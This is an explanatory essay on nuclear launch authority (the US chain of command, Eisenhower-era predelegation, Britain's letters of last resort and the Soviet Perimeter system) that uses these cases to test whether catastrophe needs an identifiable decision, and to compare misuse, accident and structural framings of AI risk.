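# Catastrophe without a decision to cause it: nuclear launch systems and AI

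## What a decision point is, and why nuclear weapons seem to need one

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures and equipment through which a government orders the use of its nuclear weapons and prevents any use it has not ordered. In the United States only the president can give the order, a power that officials call sole authority. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, dates the written rule to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted it. The Defense Department restated the rule to Congress in 2024.

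This arrangement makes it easy to conclude that a nuclear catastrophe requires somebody to choose it. Air Force doctrine from 2015, quoted by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2017) in *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, holds that nuclear use "will always be a political decision and not a military one". The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." More recently, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* applies this idea to artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon but makes people more likely to start one.

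People who worry about AI often compare it with nuclear weapons, and they tend to carry over the assumption that someone must decide to cause a catastrophe. But some of the harms they fear would come from many ordinary uses of AI, or from programs reacting to one another, and it is hard to say who would have ordered them. Before applying the assumption to AI, it helps to know how far nuclear war itself depends on a person choosing it.

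### How a launch order travels

The US chain begins with satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket almost as soon as it fires. Ground stations pass the data to three command centres. The North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, Strategic Command in Omaha runs the nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon sends launch orders. Radars at five sites can confirm missiles in mid-flight about ten minutes after launch. Warning teams judge how confident they are that an attack is real. If their confidence is high, officers bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference, and finally the president.

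A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase, the "football", which holds a menu of strike plans that planners and lawyers have prepared over years. The president can pick one, ask for another, or wait. The president reads a code from a card to prove their identity, and the Pentagon centre then turns the choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. That takes about a minute. In the missile fields, crews of two officers compare the message with codes from a locked safe and turn their keys together. Land-based missiles can launch as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarines need about fifteen. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight. Experts cited by Knight-Boyle estimate that a president facing an apparent attack would have less than ten minutes to decide.

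The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) estimates that all this takes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Officers at Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the land-based missiles, describe two aims for their part of it. "Positive control" means that the missiles launch when the president orders it, whatever stands in the way. "Nuclear surety" means that they never launch otherwise. If engineers achieved both aims perfectly, a launch would happen if and only if a president ordered one, and the danger of nuclear war, at least on the American side, would depend only on what one person decides. This is the strongest reason to think that nuclear catastrophe needs a discrete choice by a known person.

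### Four kinds of launch

But the order can go wrong in more than one way. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) defines a deliberate attack as one that leaders decide on with accurate information. In an inadvertent attack, leaders wrongly conclude that an enemy has attacked them and fire in response. The paper defines accidental and unauthorised launches together, as cases where safeguards fail and a weapon launches or explodes without direction from leaders.

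Unauthorised launches need to be distinguished from accidental ones here because they involve a decision. An officer who gets round the locks and fires a missile without authority has still chosen to fire it, whereas no one chooses a launch caused by an equipment fault.

Only deliberate launch fully fits the assumption. Inadvertent launch comes close, since there is a leader, a conference and an order. But the leader means to respond to a nuclear war and in fact starts one, and would presumably have refused if anyone had described the choice that way. In an unauthorised launch, someone without the authority to launch decides to do so, and in an accidental launch nobody decides.

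How much this matters depends on which kinds of launch are likely. Knight-Boyle rates the chance of an American weapon launching without a presidential order as extremely low, because of locks on the weapons, authentication codes and the rule that several people must turn keys at once. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher judges that a launch by miscalculation is arguably a higher risk today than a massive attack by another nuclear power. Neither gives a numerical estimate. If both are right, decades of engineering have dealt fairly well with launches that no leader orders, and much of the remaining danger is that a leader will order one in error, for instance after a false alarm.

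### The threat that leaves something to chance

Strategists understood early that war could come without anyone quite choosing it, and they found a use for that possibility. The classic account, in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), starts from a problem with nuclear threats. Carrying one out would be ruinous for the side that made it, so an opponent has good reason to doubt that a leader with a free choice would do so. Saying "I may attack" is even worse, because it shows that the speaker has kept the option of doing nothing.

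Schelling's solution was a threat in which "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control". Suppose American forces go on alert whenever the Soviet Union acts aggressively. A false alarm or a panicky reaction is then more likely to end in war, so the overall risk of war rises even if the United States is no more likely to choose war deliberately. Soviet leaders can see that the danger rises and falls with their own behaviour, and the threat is believable because it does not require anyone to prefer war.

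In the purest version, Schelling imagines a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and a certain result sets off total war. The box's owner tells the Russians the odds and shows them that he cannot stop it until they meet his demands. War could then start without his ever deciding to start it. A more everyday example has two people in a rowing boat. "Row, or I'll tip the boat over" is hard to believe, but rocking the boat so that it might tip over is persuasive, provided that the danger is real.

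A threat that carries only a small risk of war is also less dangerous to the threatener if it fails. If the chance of all-out war is one in twenty and the opponent defies the threat, the odds are still nineteen to one that both sides survive. But the risk accumulates. At 1 per cent a week, one of Schelling's figures, the chance of disaster is above 9 per cent after ten weeks and above 40 per cent after a year, so the tactic makes sense only if the opponent can comply quickly.

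Schelling therefore redefined brinkmanship, describing the brink of war as a curved slope that is irregular all the way down and gets steeper towards the bottom. Neither the people standing on it nor the onlookers can tell how likely the next step is to end in a fall. He contrasted this with a cliff edge, where a person stands firmly and decides whether to jump.

The chance comes partly from machines and partly from government. A cabinet's decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies are ready, and what an official does on delegated authority. Schelling argued that even an orderly government with fairly calm leaders is an imperfect decision system in this sense.

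However, no government has built the box, and in most of the ways a crisis might slide into war, somebody still gives the last order. Schelling acknowledged this when he remarked that decisions cause war. He added that accidents can trigger decisions, and concluded that governments should constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents. The two texts are consistent if we distinguish the decision to risk war from the decision to go to war. A leader can knowingly take the risk and then face the decision to go to war in a panic, or never face it. Schelling relies on reasoning and illustration, and does not measure how often crises work like this.

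A later chapter of the book models the pressure to strike first mathematically. Two countries each value peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at *h* (less than 1), suffering one at −*h*, and a simultaneous attack at 0, so both prefer peace. Each has some known probability *P* of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or a mistake. A country that waits can therefore expect (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and a country that strikes can expect (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is better only if *P* is less than 1 − *h*.

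With *h* at 0.5, a country can tolerate up to an even chance that the other will attack irrationally. With *h* at 0.9, the limit drops to one in ten. Schelling had wanted to see whether each side's fear would gradually increase the other's, but in his model the change is sudden. Below the limit, the two sides' fears add nothing to the danger. Once either country's *P* crosses it, both attack, each for good reasons, though both would have preferred peace.

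Leaders make decisions throughout this model, but the result depends largely on *h*, the advantage of surprise, which in turn depends on purchases other people made years earlier. Schelling pointed out in his 1960 article that spending on better warning gives a government a few minutes to fire before its missiles are lost, while spending on forces that can survive an attack, such as submarines, lets it wait and find out whether the alarm was real. Such forces also let its opponent be calmer.

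### Misuse, accident and structure in AI

The same assumption appeared in discussions of AI as a way of classifying risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found that analysts commonly divided the risks into misuse and accident. Misuse covers harm from people who use AI unethically. The clearest case is malicious use, such as faking video for political disruption or using drones to carry bombs. Accident covers harm from systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road.

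Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both headings direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed a third, structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the conditions and incentives under which people act, and how existing incentives shape the technology. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Mobilising an army by rail required interlocking timetables and a fast, all-or-nothing decision. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but on one prominent reading this way of mobilising helped to bring on and widen a war that resulted largely from defensive moves. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered.

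They also give a nuclear example. If AI made it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, states might doubt that their forces could survive a first strike, and would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. In Schelling's terms, AI could raise *h* without taking any part in the fighting.

The misuse, accident and structural perspectives differ on what would happen if one person behaved differently. On the misuse or accident view, a less malicious user or a more careful engineer would significantly reduce the danger. The structural view is based on the assumption that in many situations the danger would stay about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

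Structural pressures can cause harm through choices that particular people make, as one of their own examples shows. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, critics first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

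In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) went further and argued that most existential risk ("x-risk", the risk of human extinction or something comparable) from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. He argued that calling it accident risk excuses developers, who could see the danger but took it too lightly. The term "misuse" suggests that someone intends the harm, but in his view almost nobody wants to destroy the world, while many people will accept some risk of doing so for a large personal benefit.

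Several readers replied that calling a disaster an "accident" excuses no one. Aviation engineers speak of accidents and people still blame the manufacturer, and the presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Others wanted to keep a plain distinction between disasters that the people who switched on the AI wanted and those they did not. Krueger answered that he mainly objected to treating the two terms as a complete list. Much of the exchange is about the connotations of "accident", but Krueger is right that the list is incomplete. One defender of the word gave a good example of what the list leaves out, a war with advanced AI on both sides in which humanity dies in the crossfire. The machines might do just what their operators intended, and neither side would have to be malicious.

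AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how many people are involved. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, grant one useful similarity. Both technologies need scarce physical inputs, enriched uranium or plutonium in one case and advanced chips in the other, and the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI. But firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. Moving reactors or centrifuges across a border is easy to notice, whereas very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly, and further training cheaply removes its safeguards. These facts suggest that a single developer's refusal would often leave others to go ahead, but they concern who can build AI and don't show that any catastrophe would be equally spread out.

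Another comparison, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat*, likens AI to nuclear winter, the climatic aftermath of nuclear war, rather than to a sudden exchange of missiles. In a nuclear winter, harm spreads through global systems in uncertain cascades. On this view, the risk from AI is accumulative, built up from many smaller harms, whereas a nuclear strike is decisive.

### Decision points and the five questions

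A decision point is a moment when an identifiable person or body, knowing the stakes, can choose whether a harm happens. An upstream decision is an earlier choice, such as to build, arm, delegate or release, that makes the harm possible without ordering it. Examples are switching off the Uber car's brake and buying missiles that cannot survive an attack.

A decision point does not require an order. In April 1945 Harry Truman, less than two weeks into the presidency, read a memorandum written on the assumption that the United States would use the atomic bomb on Japan. The July directive ordering the bombings cited the approval of the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff but did not mention the president. Some historians conclude that Truman never truly decided to use the bomb. Knight-Boyle accepts much of this but holds that Truman could have prevented the bombings and chose not to.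 That is enough to meet the definition above, because someone who can knowingly stop a harm can choose whether it happens.

Five questions test whether a decision point exists:

1. Is there a moment at which the outcome is still open?
2. Is there a chooser with the authority to settle it?
3. Does the chooser know the stakes?
4. Is there time to choose?
5. Would refusal have prevented the harm?

The simplest case is a president who wants to strike another country first, with no attack under way. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, places the moment of decision in a conference call, which the president can convene at any hour and which ends when the president names an option. The president clearly has the authority to decide, since advisers may argue but none has a veto. The president also hears the stakes, because the head of Strategic Command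 explains the options and their consequences. Blair, a former missile launch officer, reports that other advisers have often failed to join in time in exercises and real incidents. The advice may therefore be thin, but any president would understand what the order means.

There is plenty of time, because no missile is on its way. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have used that time to ask why the president was calling about nuclear weapons at all. If the president decides against the strike, it does not happen, because nobody else has the authority to order it. The answer to all five questions is yes.

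The answers change further down the chain. William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, told a radio programme that Wellerstein worked on that the secretary is not in the chain of command, so an objection from that office has no legal force. A launch officer does have a moment to decide before turning the key, but knows far less than those higher up. Matching codes show that an order is authentic, but not that it is lawful or sane. In the 1970s Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for the job, asked how he could tell whether an order was lawful or sane, and the Air Force removed him after he kept asking.

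One officer's refusal would not prevent the launch either. Five crews control a squadron of fifty missiles, and the votes of any two are enough to fire them. If three crews, six officers in all, refused, the missiles would still launch unless a fourth crew also refused.

Experts disagree about whether anyone between the president and the crews could stop the strike. The political scientist Peter Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that a president would need many people to cooperate and that their questions would slow things down. Kehler points out that officers have a legal duty to refuse an illegal order. Blair is unconvinced, because the order normally goes straight from the Pentagon to the crews and a countermanding message from Strategic Command would almost certainly arrive too late. Wellerstein thinks relying on disobedience means hoping that the system will break in a convenient way. The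 sceptics have the stronger case when the order is rash but not plainly mad, because officers would then have little legal ground for refusing it.

Small changes to the case undermine these answers. If the screens show incoming missiles, the president may have six minutes or less and cannot be sure that the attack is real, which puts the third and fourth answers in doubt. The second answer, that authority rests with the president, is right only if no one else has that authority, but presidents from Dwight Eisenhower to Ronald Reagan gave military commanders extensive authority in advance.

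## Launch authority given in advance

Predelegation is a president's advance permission for military commanders to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions without a further order. American presidents began giving it in 1956 and kept it secret for decades. Historians knew roughly what had happened by the 1980s, but the first documents came out with the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The archive, an independent research library at George Washington University, got many of the documents by appealing against official secrecy. Censors have blacked out large parts of them.

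### From air defence to retaliation

In April 1956 Dwight Eisenhower authorised air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States, and detailed procedures followed in December. Wellerstein (2020), in *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*, describes a broader draft from February 1957, under which a commander could use nuclear weapons if he could not get a decision from the president or judged that there was no time for one. The draft ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks, limited their number and size to what was necessary, and required an immediate report to the president. Even so, Wellerstein concludes that a hostile attack nearly anywhere would have met its conditions.

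On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved guidelines that extended the advance authority to cover attacks from the sea, attacks by Soviet or Chinese forces on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. The guidelines had no effect until he also approved detailed instructions, which took another two and a half years.

Much of the work was about wording. In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, reviewed a draft in September 1958. The draft defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital military threat to the United States or to major American forces, but one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a big American port underwater. It also let commanders assume that any unidentified submarine or aircraft making an attack was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether,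 during fighting in the Middle East, such a craft might belong to a Middle Eastern country. Another clause allowed defending commanders to strike attacking forces inside Soviet or Chinese territory, and Lay pointed out that with long-range weapons this could amount to retaliation.

Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, quotes Eisenhower as saying in June 1958 that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", although he accepted that a fast response might need more delegation. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. In November 1959 he asked the deputy secretary of defense to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the text the same way. Late that year he approved instructions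 from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to the commanders of American forces in the Atlantic and Europe and of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers.

Burr notes that the instructions granting this permission mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first.

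### The Atlantic commander's instructions

The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* reproduces the declassified parts of one set of instructions. The parallel text in the department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* (Strategic Air Command) fills some of the gaps. Both are incomplete, and later versions may have replaced them.

The president designated the Atlantic commander by his post. The Strategic Air Command text calls such officers "Authorizing Commanders". They could use nuclear weapons only in "circumstances of grave necessity", when urgency clearly left no time for a specific decision by the president or someone empowered to act for him. Their authority lasted until they could communicate with one of those people. Each commander also had to make sure that he did not assume this authority "through accident or misinformation".

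Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States had stricter rules. The Joint Chiefs assumed that the president would know about as much as the Defense Department about who had attacked and how heavily. Retaliation therefore required the president's order, unless the president and the department could no longer communicate.

An admiral at sea or at a distant headquarters might not know whether there had been an attack. The Joint Chiefs told him to use "all means available" to find out. He had to identify every possible channel of communication beforehand and be ready to use it. He could assume "that an attack has occurred on the United States" only if he established that communication was impossible.

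The word "only" stopped the commander from assuming the worst because one telephone line was dead. But the rule also allowed the commander to treat silence on every channel as proof of an attack. Retaliating without an order required both that an attack had taken place and that nobody could reach the president, and silence directly showed only that nobody could reach the president. The section on retaliation refers back to a procedure for authenticating an attack, and the rule about silence appears to be part of that procedure. The blacked-out pages may have required more evidence, but the released text does not mention any.

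Silence on every channel is stronger evidence of a nuclear attack when communications rarely fail for other reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that on an ordinary day the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 and the chance that faults alone cut every channel is 1 in 10,000. If an attack would certainly cut every channel, total silence means an attack about one time in eleven. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, the same silence means an attack about ten times in eleven. Adding channels strengthens the evidence by making total silence without an attack rarer, unless a single fault can disable them all.

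The commander would have to estimate these chances himself, with no one to ask. Eisenhower had wanted it to be "very clear" that a commander "knew in fact" that a nuclear attack on the continental United States had occurred. Inferring an attack from silence is weaker than knowing of one. The Joint Chiefs added one safeguard, a warning to bomber crews that a recall might reach them before they got to their targets, but missiles could not be recalled.

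### Bundy's and McNamara's objections

The case for predelegation is that the president and most of the president's successors worked in Washington, so if only they could order retaliation, an enemy might hope to prevent it by destroying the city first. Thousands of people might then be standing by their weapons with nobody authorized to give them an order. *Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Smith and Bowie, 1957), a memorandum to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, recommended accepting predelegation to Strategic Air Command for cases where a nuclear attack cut off communication with the president.

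A threat deters only people who know or suspect that it exists, but Eisenhower went to great lengths to hide predelegation. Dulles feared that the instructions would leak and that allies would respond by restricting American nuclear weapons or expelling American forces. State Department officials also saw a political advantage in the president keeping control. Soviet planners may well have guessed that such an arrangement existed, but the secrecy suggests that Eisenhower valued predelegation more for making retaliation possible than for signaling that it was.

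Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster showed John F. Kennedy the book of advance authorisations on 19 January 1961, the day before Kennedy's inauguration (Burr 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). Eleven days later McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that under these "decisions-in-advance" a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place, and they were in force during the Berlin crisis of 1961–62 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

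Bundy worried that a commander who correctly saw that fighting had begun might make it far worse. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told other officials in January 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He concluded that only the president should decide to launch in response to an apparent nuclear attack.

Officials had already discussed how this could happen. According to the State Department's 1961 *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, Stern had recently done a six-month study and found a serious danger of nuclear accidents. He suggested that if a weapon accidentally exploded at the airfield near Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha, an aircraft commander on alert at Lincoln, 40 miles away, might see the mushroom cloud and conclude that the country was under attack.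 The head of a major command would have had better sources of information than the junior officers Stern was talking about. But the explosion might also have cut off communication with the headquarters, leaving even a careful officer with only the mushroom cloud and the loss of contact to judge by.

McNamara nevertheless recommended in March 1964 that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions. Censors have withheld the one observation he attached, and none of the released papers explains why he recommended approval. He may have thought it more dangerous to have an arsenal nobody could use after a strike on Washington, or he may have thought the new instructions were safer than the old ones. Predelegation makes a response to a real attack more likely, but it also increases the risk of a launch on a false alarm. McNamara's record suggests that someone could fully understand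 that risk and still accept it.

### Renewal and revision under Johnson

Johnson approved the update on 26 March 1964, on the understanding that it was basically the same as Eisenhower's version. By then the instructions were code-named Furtherance. They applied only if commanders could not reach anyone "empowered to act" for the president. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, describes a military aide's notes on who would take charge if commanders could not reach the president. The notes gave power to the vice president and then to McNamara, which did not match the legal order of succession. The country had no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House was next in line.

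That autumn Barry Goldwater, Johnson's Republican opponent, raised predelegation in the election campaign. Johnson replied in a speech in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy, who had stayed on as national security adviser, told him privately that this was inaccurate and advised him to acknowledge that instructions existed for some very specialised cases. Johnson did not correct the record. Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, then summarised for him what he had approved:

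| Situation | What commanders could attack | Duty to contact the president |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | Military targets in the air | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Military targets at sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
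| Nuclear attack on the United States, after it has happened | The Soviet Union | Every effort |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Every effort consistent with preserving the command |

Commanders had the most freedom where the explosions would be far from cities. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was much less serious if they would hit only military forces. The limit in the last row was meant to keep a battle in Europe from turning into an attack on the Soviet Union, which partly answers Bundy's 1961 objection. But it would have worked only if Soviet leaders had also kept the war limited after nuclear weapons hit their troops. The National Security Archive notes that Soviet leaders publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war.

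Four years later Johnson's advisers found a serious problem with the instructions. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, told Johnson on 14 October that the existing orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked and the president was dead or missing. The orders applied whichever country was responsible, and even if the attack was small or accidental. They also provided for a nuclear response to a conventional attack. Bundy's 1964 summary had mentioned only the Soviet Union as a target.

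A commander who followed the old orders could have destroyed a country that had done nothing. "This was dangerous," said Walt Rostow, who had replaced Bundy. Clifford recommended that commanders be able to respond against one country and on a limited scale. He also recommended that they answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

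### The British letters of last resort

Britain prepares differently for the loss of its government. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* describes how a new prime minister receives a briefing on what British nuclear weapons can do and then writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the country's missile submarines. The letters apply if an attack has killed or incapacitated both the prime minister and a designated second person. Forces News reports that each submarine keeps its letter in a safe inside another safe. The prime minister is thought to have four options: to retaliate, not to retaliate, to let the submarine's commander decide, or to place the submarine under American or Australian command if possible.

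The list of options rests on press reports. Pashby (2026), in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters*, asked the Ministry of Defence about the options in July 2026, as Andy Burnham was succeeding Keir Starmer. The ministry replied that it held no relevant documents. The Cabinet Office administers the letters, and the ministry has said that nobody keeps old ones once they are replaced. James Callaghan, who held office from 1976 to 1979, is the only former prime minister to have discussed his thinking, according to the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*. He generally favoured retaliation, reluctantly and as a last resort.

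In 1983, according to *Letters of last resort* on Kris Yotam's wiki, British submarine commanders were to open a letter from the head of the fleet after an evident nuclear attack on Britain, or if naval communications had stopped for four hours. That letter set out the conditions for opening a second letter, from the prime minister. Today's commanders also go through a series of checks, which the government has not published.

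If a British submarine loses contact with the government, the captain must therefore read the prime minister's letter before firing, and the letter may forbid an attack. American commanders knew in advance what their instructions allowed. The two systems are most alike if the prime minister writes "use your own judgement", because the captain must then decide both whether the government has gone and whether to fire. If the letter orders retaliation, the captain decides only whether the government has gone. Every prime minister also has to write a letter, whereas Kennedy could keep Eisenhower's policy by doing nothing.

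### Choosing an act and choosing a rule

A president deciding whether to order a strike faces a particular enemy and has a particular set of reports, however poor, and can decide that this case does not justify the order. A president who signs predelegation instructions is choosing a rule that settles cases that have not happened yet. The person who later applies the rule has the narrower job of judging whether the case in front of him meets its conditions.

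Eisenhower's approval passes most of the five questions. He had a clear moment to choose, the authority to refuse, and more than three years to think about it. If he had refused, commanders would have had no permission to launch without him. He also understood in general what nuclear war would mean. He could not know whether a silence that triggered his rule would come from a Soviet attack or from an accident at Omaha. His choice was an upstream decision. So was Kennedy's choice to leave the instructions in place, since he had been briefed and warned and could have cancelled them.

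The commander, by contrast, would have faced the actual case with authority to act, but would have known very little about it. He would have had anywhere from minutes, if bombers were approaching, to perhaps hours, if he was still trying to reach Washington. Refusing would certainly have held back his own forces, but it might not have prevented the harm, because other commanders held similar permissions and could also have been unable to reach Washington. It is also unclear how free he would have been to refuse. The 1959 instructions authorised retaliation, whereas Clifford described the orders in force before October 1968 as requiring it.

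A good argument for choosing by rule is that there is time to revise a rule before it is needed. Eisenhower could rework his drafts, and Johnson's advisers could correct a terrible mistake at a meeting that was mainly about Vietnam. A president with six minutes to interpret a radar warning doesn't have that time. But a wrong rule stays wrong until someone notices, and very few people had read this one and could check it. The error that Clifford described was in the orders that Johnson had approved in 1964, and perhaps in earlier versions too.

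If a bomb had gone off by accident in those years, killing the president and cutting communications, a commander might have tried every channel, concluded that the country was under attack, and launched against the Soviet Union and China. He could have done this while following his instructions exactly. The president would have chosen the rule years earlier without choosing this war, and the commander would have considered only whether the rule's conditions were met, not whether the war should happen.

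Nobody outside the government knows whether American commanders hold such permission today. Blair's research indicates that predelegation lasted until at least the late 1980s. The released papers do not show what Richard Nixon did with Johnson's version, and Burr notes that it may have been replaced by plans to protect people in the line of succession so that the government could keep running after an attack. Recent official promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would not rule out predelegation, since a commander with advance permission is human. Such a commander can also doubt what the silence means. Soviet engineers gave part of the job of recognising an attack to machines, in a system called Perimeter.

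## Automated retaliation

Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, is a system for ordering a Soviet, and now Russian, nuclear strike after an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. In 2011 the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty, according to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019). The Russian government has never explained how it works. Ryabikhin mentions a rumour that artificial intelligence software runs its core, but calls it unconfirmed.

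Like Eisenhower, Soviet leaders faced the risk that a strike on the capital would leave nobody able to order retaliation. Blair (2014) argues that they refused to give their generals launch authority in advance because the idea was abhorrent in a political culture of control from the top. Instead, they dug deep command bunkers and built Perimeter.

### From the general staff to the missiles

Much of what outsiders know comes from Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, an article based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. American officials confirmed key details. In Blair's account, a launch has five steps:

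1. In a crisis the general staff, the highest Soviet military body, sends a message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes that the general staff normally withholds so that lower ranks cannot launch without permission. With it, the station can order a launch by itself.
2. Electronic devices monitor the station's link to the general staff and look for signs of nuclear explosions nearby.
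3. If the link breaks and the devices detect explosions, the equipment forms a launch order, complete with unlock codes, and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away.
4. At those sites, command rockets carrying radio transmitters record the order and fire themselves.
5. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order. The nuclear missiles below launch without any help from their crews.

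Blair calls the message in the first step "fail deadly", meaning that losing contact or control leads towards attack. In a fail-safe design, losing control leads to a harmless state, as when a train brakes because the driver lets go of the handle. Once the general staff has activated the station, an enemy who cuts the line to Moscow meets one of the conditions for a launch.

On 13 November 1984, according to Blair, the Soviet general staff exercised Perimeter from a simulated war room in Leningrad. It sent the activating message to the radio station, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a large intercontinental missile, which left its silo and headed for a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, which looked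 like an ordinary test of long-range missiles.

The exercise is good evidence that an order could get from the radio station to a missile without a crew in the missile field. It is much weaker evidence about how the station would have recognised an attack, because the sensors had no attack to detect and Blair does not describe how the general staff handled that step.

### How much was automatic

The witnesses agree that the system was not permanently armed, and that someone in authority had to switch it on and would do so only in a crisis. They also agree that command rockets would relay the launch order. They disagree about whether a person still had to decide to launch those rockets once the sensors had detected signs of an attack.

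Blair wrote that only a small team had to be present, to perform "certain mechanical procedures", and that the rest was "totally automated". The journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* gives the people in the bunker a larger role, and Daily Kos (2009) gives a similar account. Three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow with a checklist. They had to check whether the system was switched on, whether they had lost all communication with the Kremlin and the commanders, and whether there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three answers were yes, the officers could launch. Soviet planners had also considered a version with no officers, but dropped it as too risky.

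Valery Yarynich, who spent much of his career on Soviet nuclear command systems, visited the bunkers in the early 1980s. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), the few officers on duty there might one day have had to decide whether to retaliate.

Soviet officials contradicted one another about automated retaliation when American researchers interviewed them for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for control systems in the missile forces, told them a system was in place to launch every surviving missile automatically. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the command rockets, so there was "no need for anyone to push a button". Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on defence industry to the Communist Party's Central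 Committee, gave a similar account. According to the summary in *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010), he said leaders could fire the command rockets themselves if they detected an attack and had no time for normal procedures, or they could lift a block, after which the sensors would control the launch.

Viktor Surikov, who had spent more than 30 years working on missiles and related systems, told Hines and colleagues in September 1993 that his own team had designed the automatic trigger. His institute's director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry had approved it. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, turned it down on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted, and nobody built it. Nine months before Surikov's interview, Korobushin had told the same researchers that the trigger existed. Andrian Danilevich, a general staff officer who advised Akhromeev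 on doctrine, supported Surikov's account. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) report in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that Danilevich said the Soviets had looked into automatic systems but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable.

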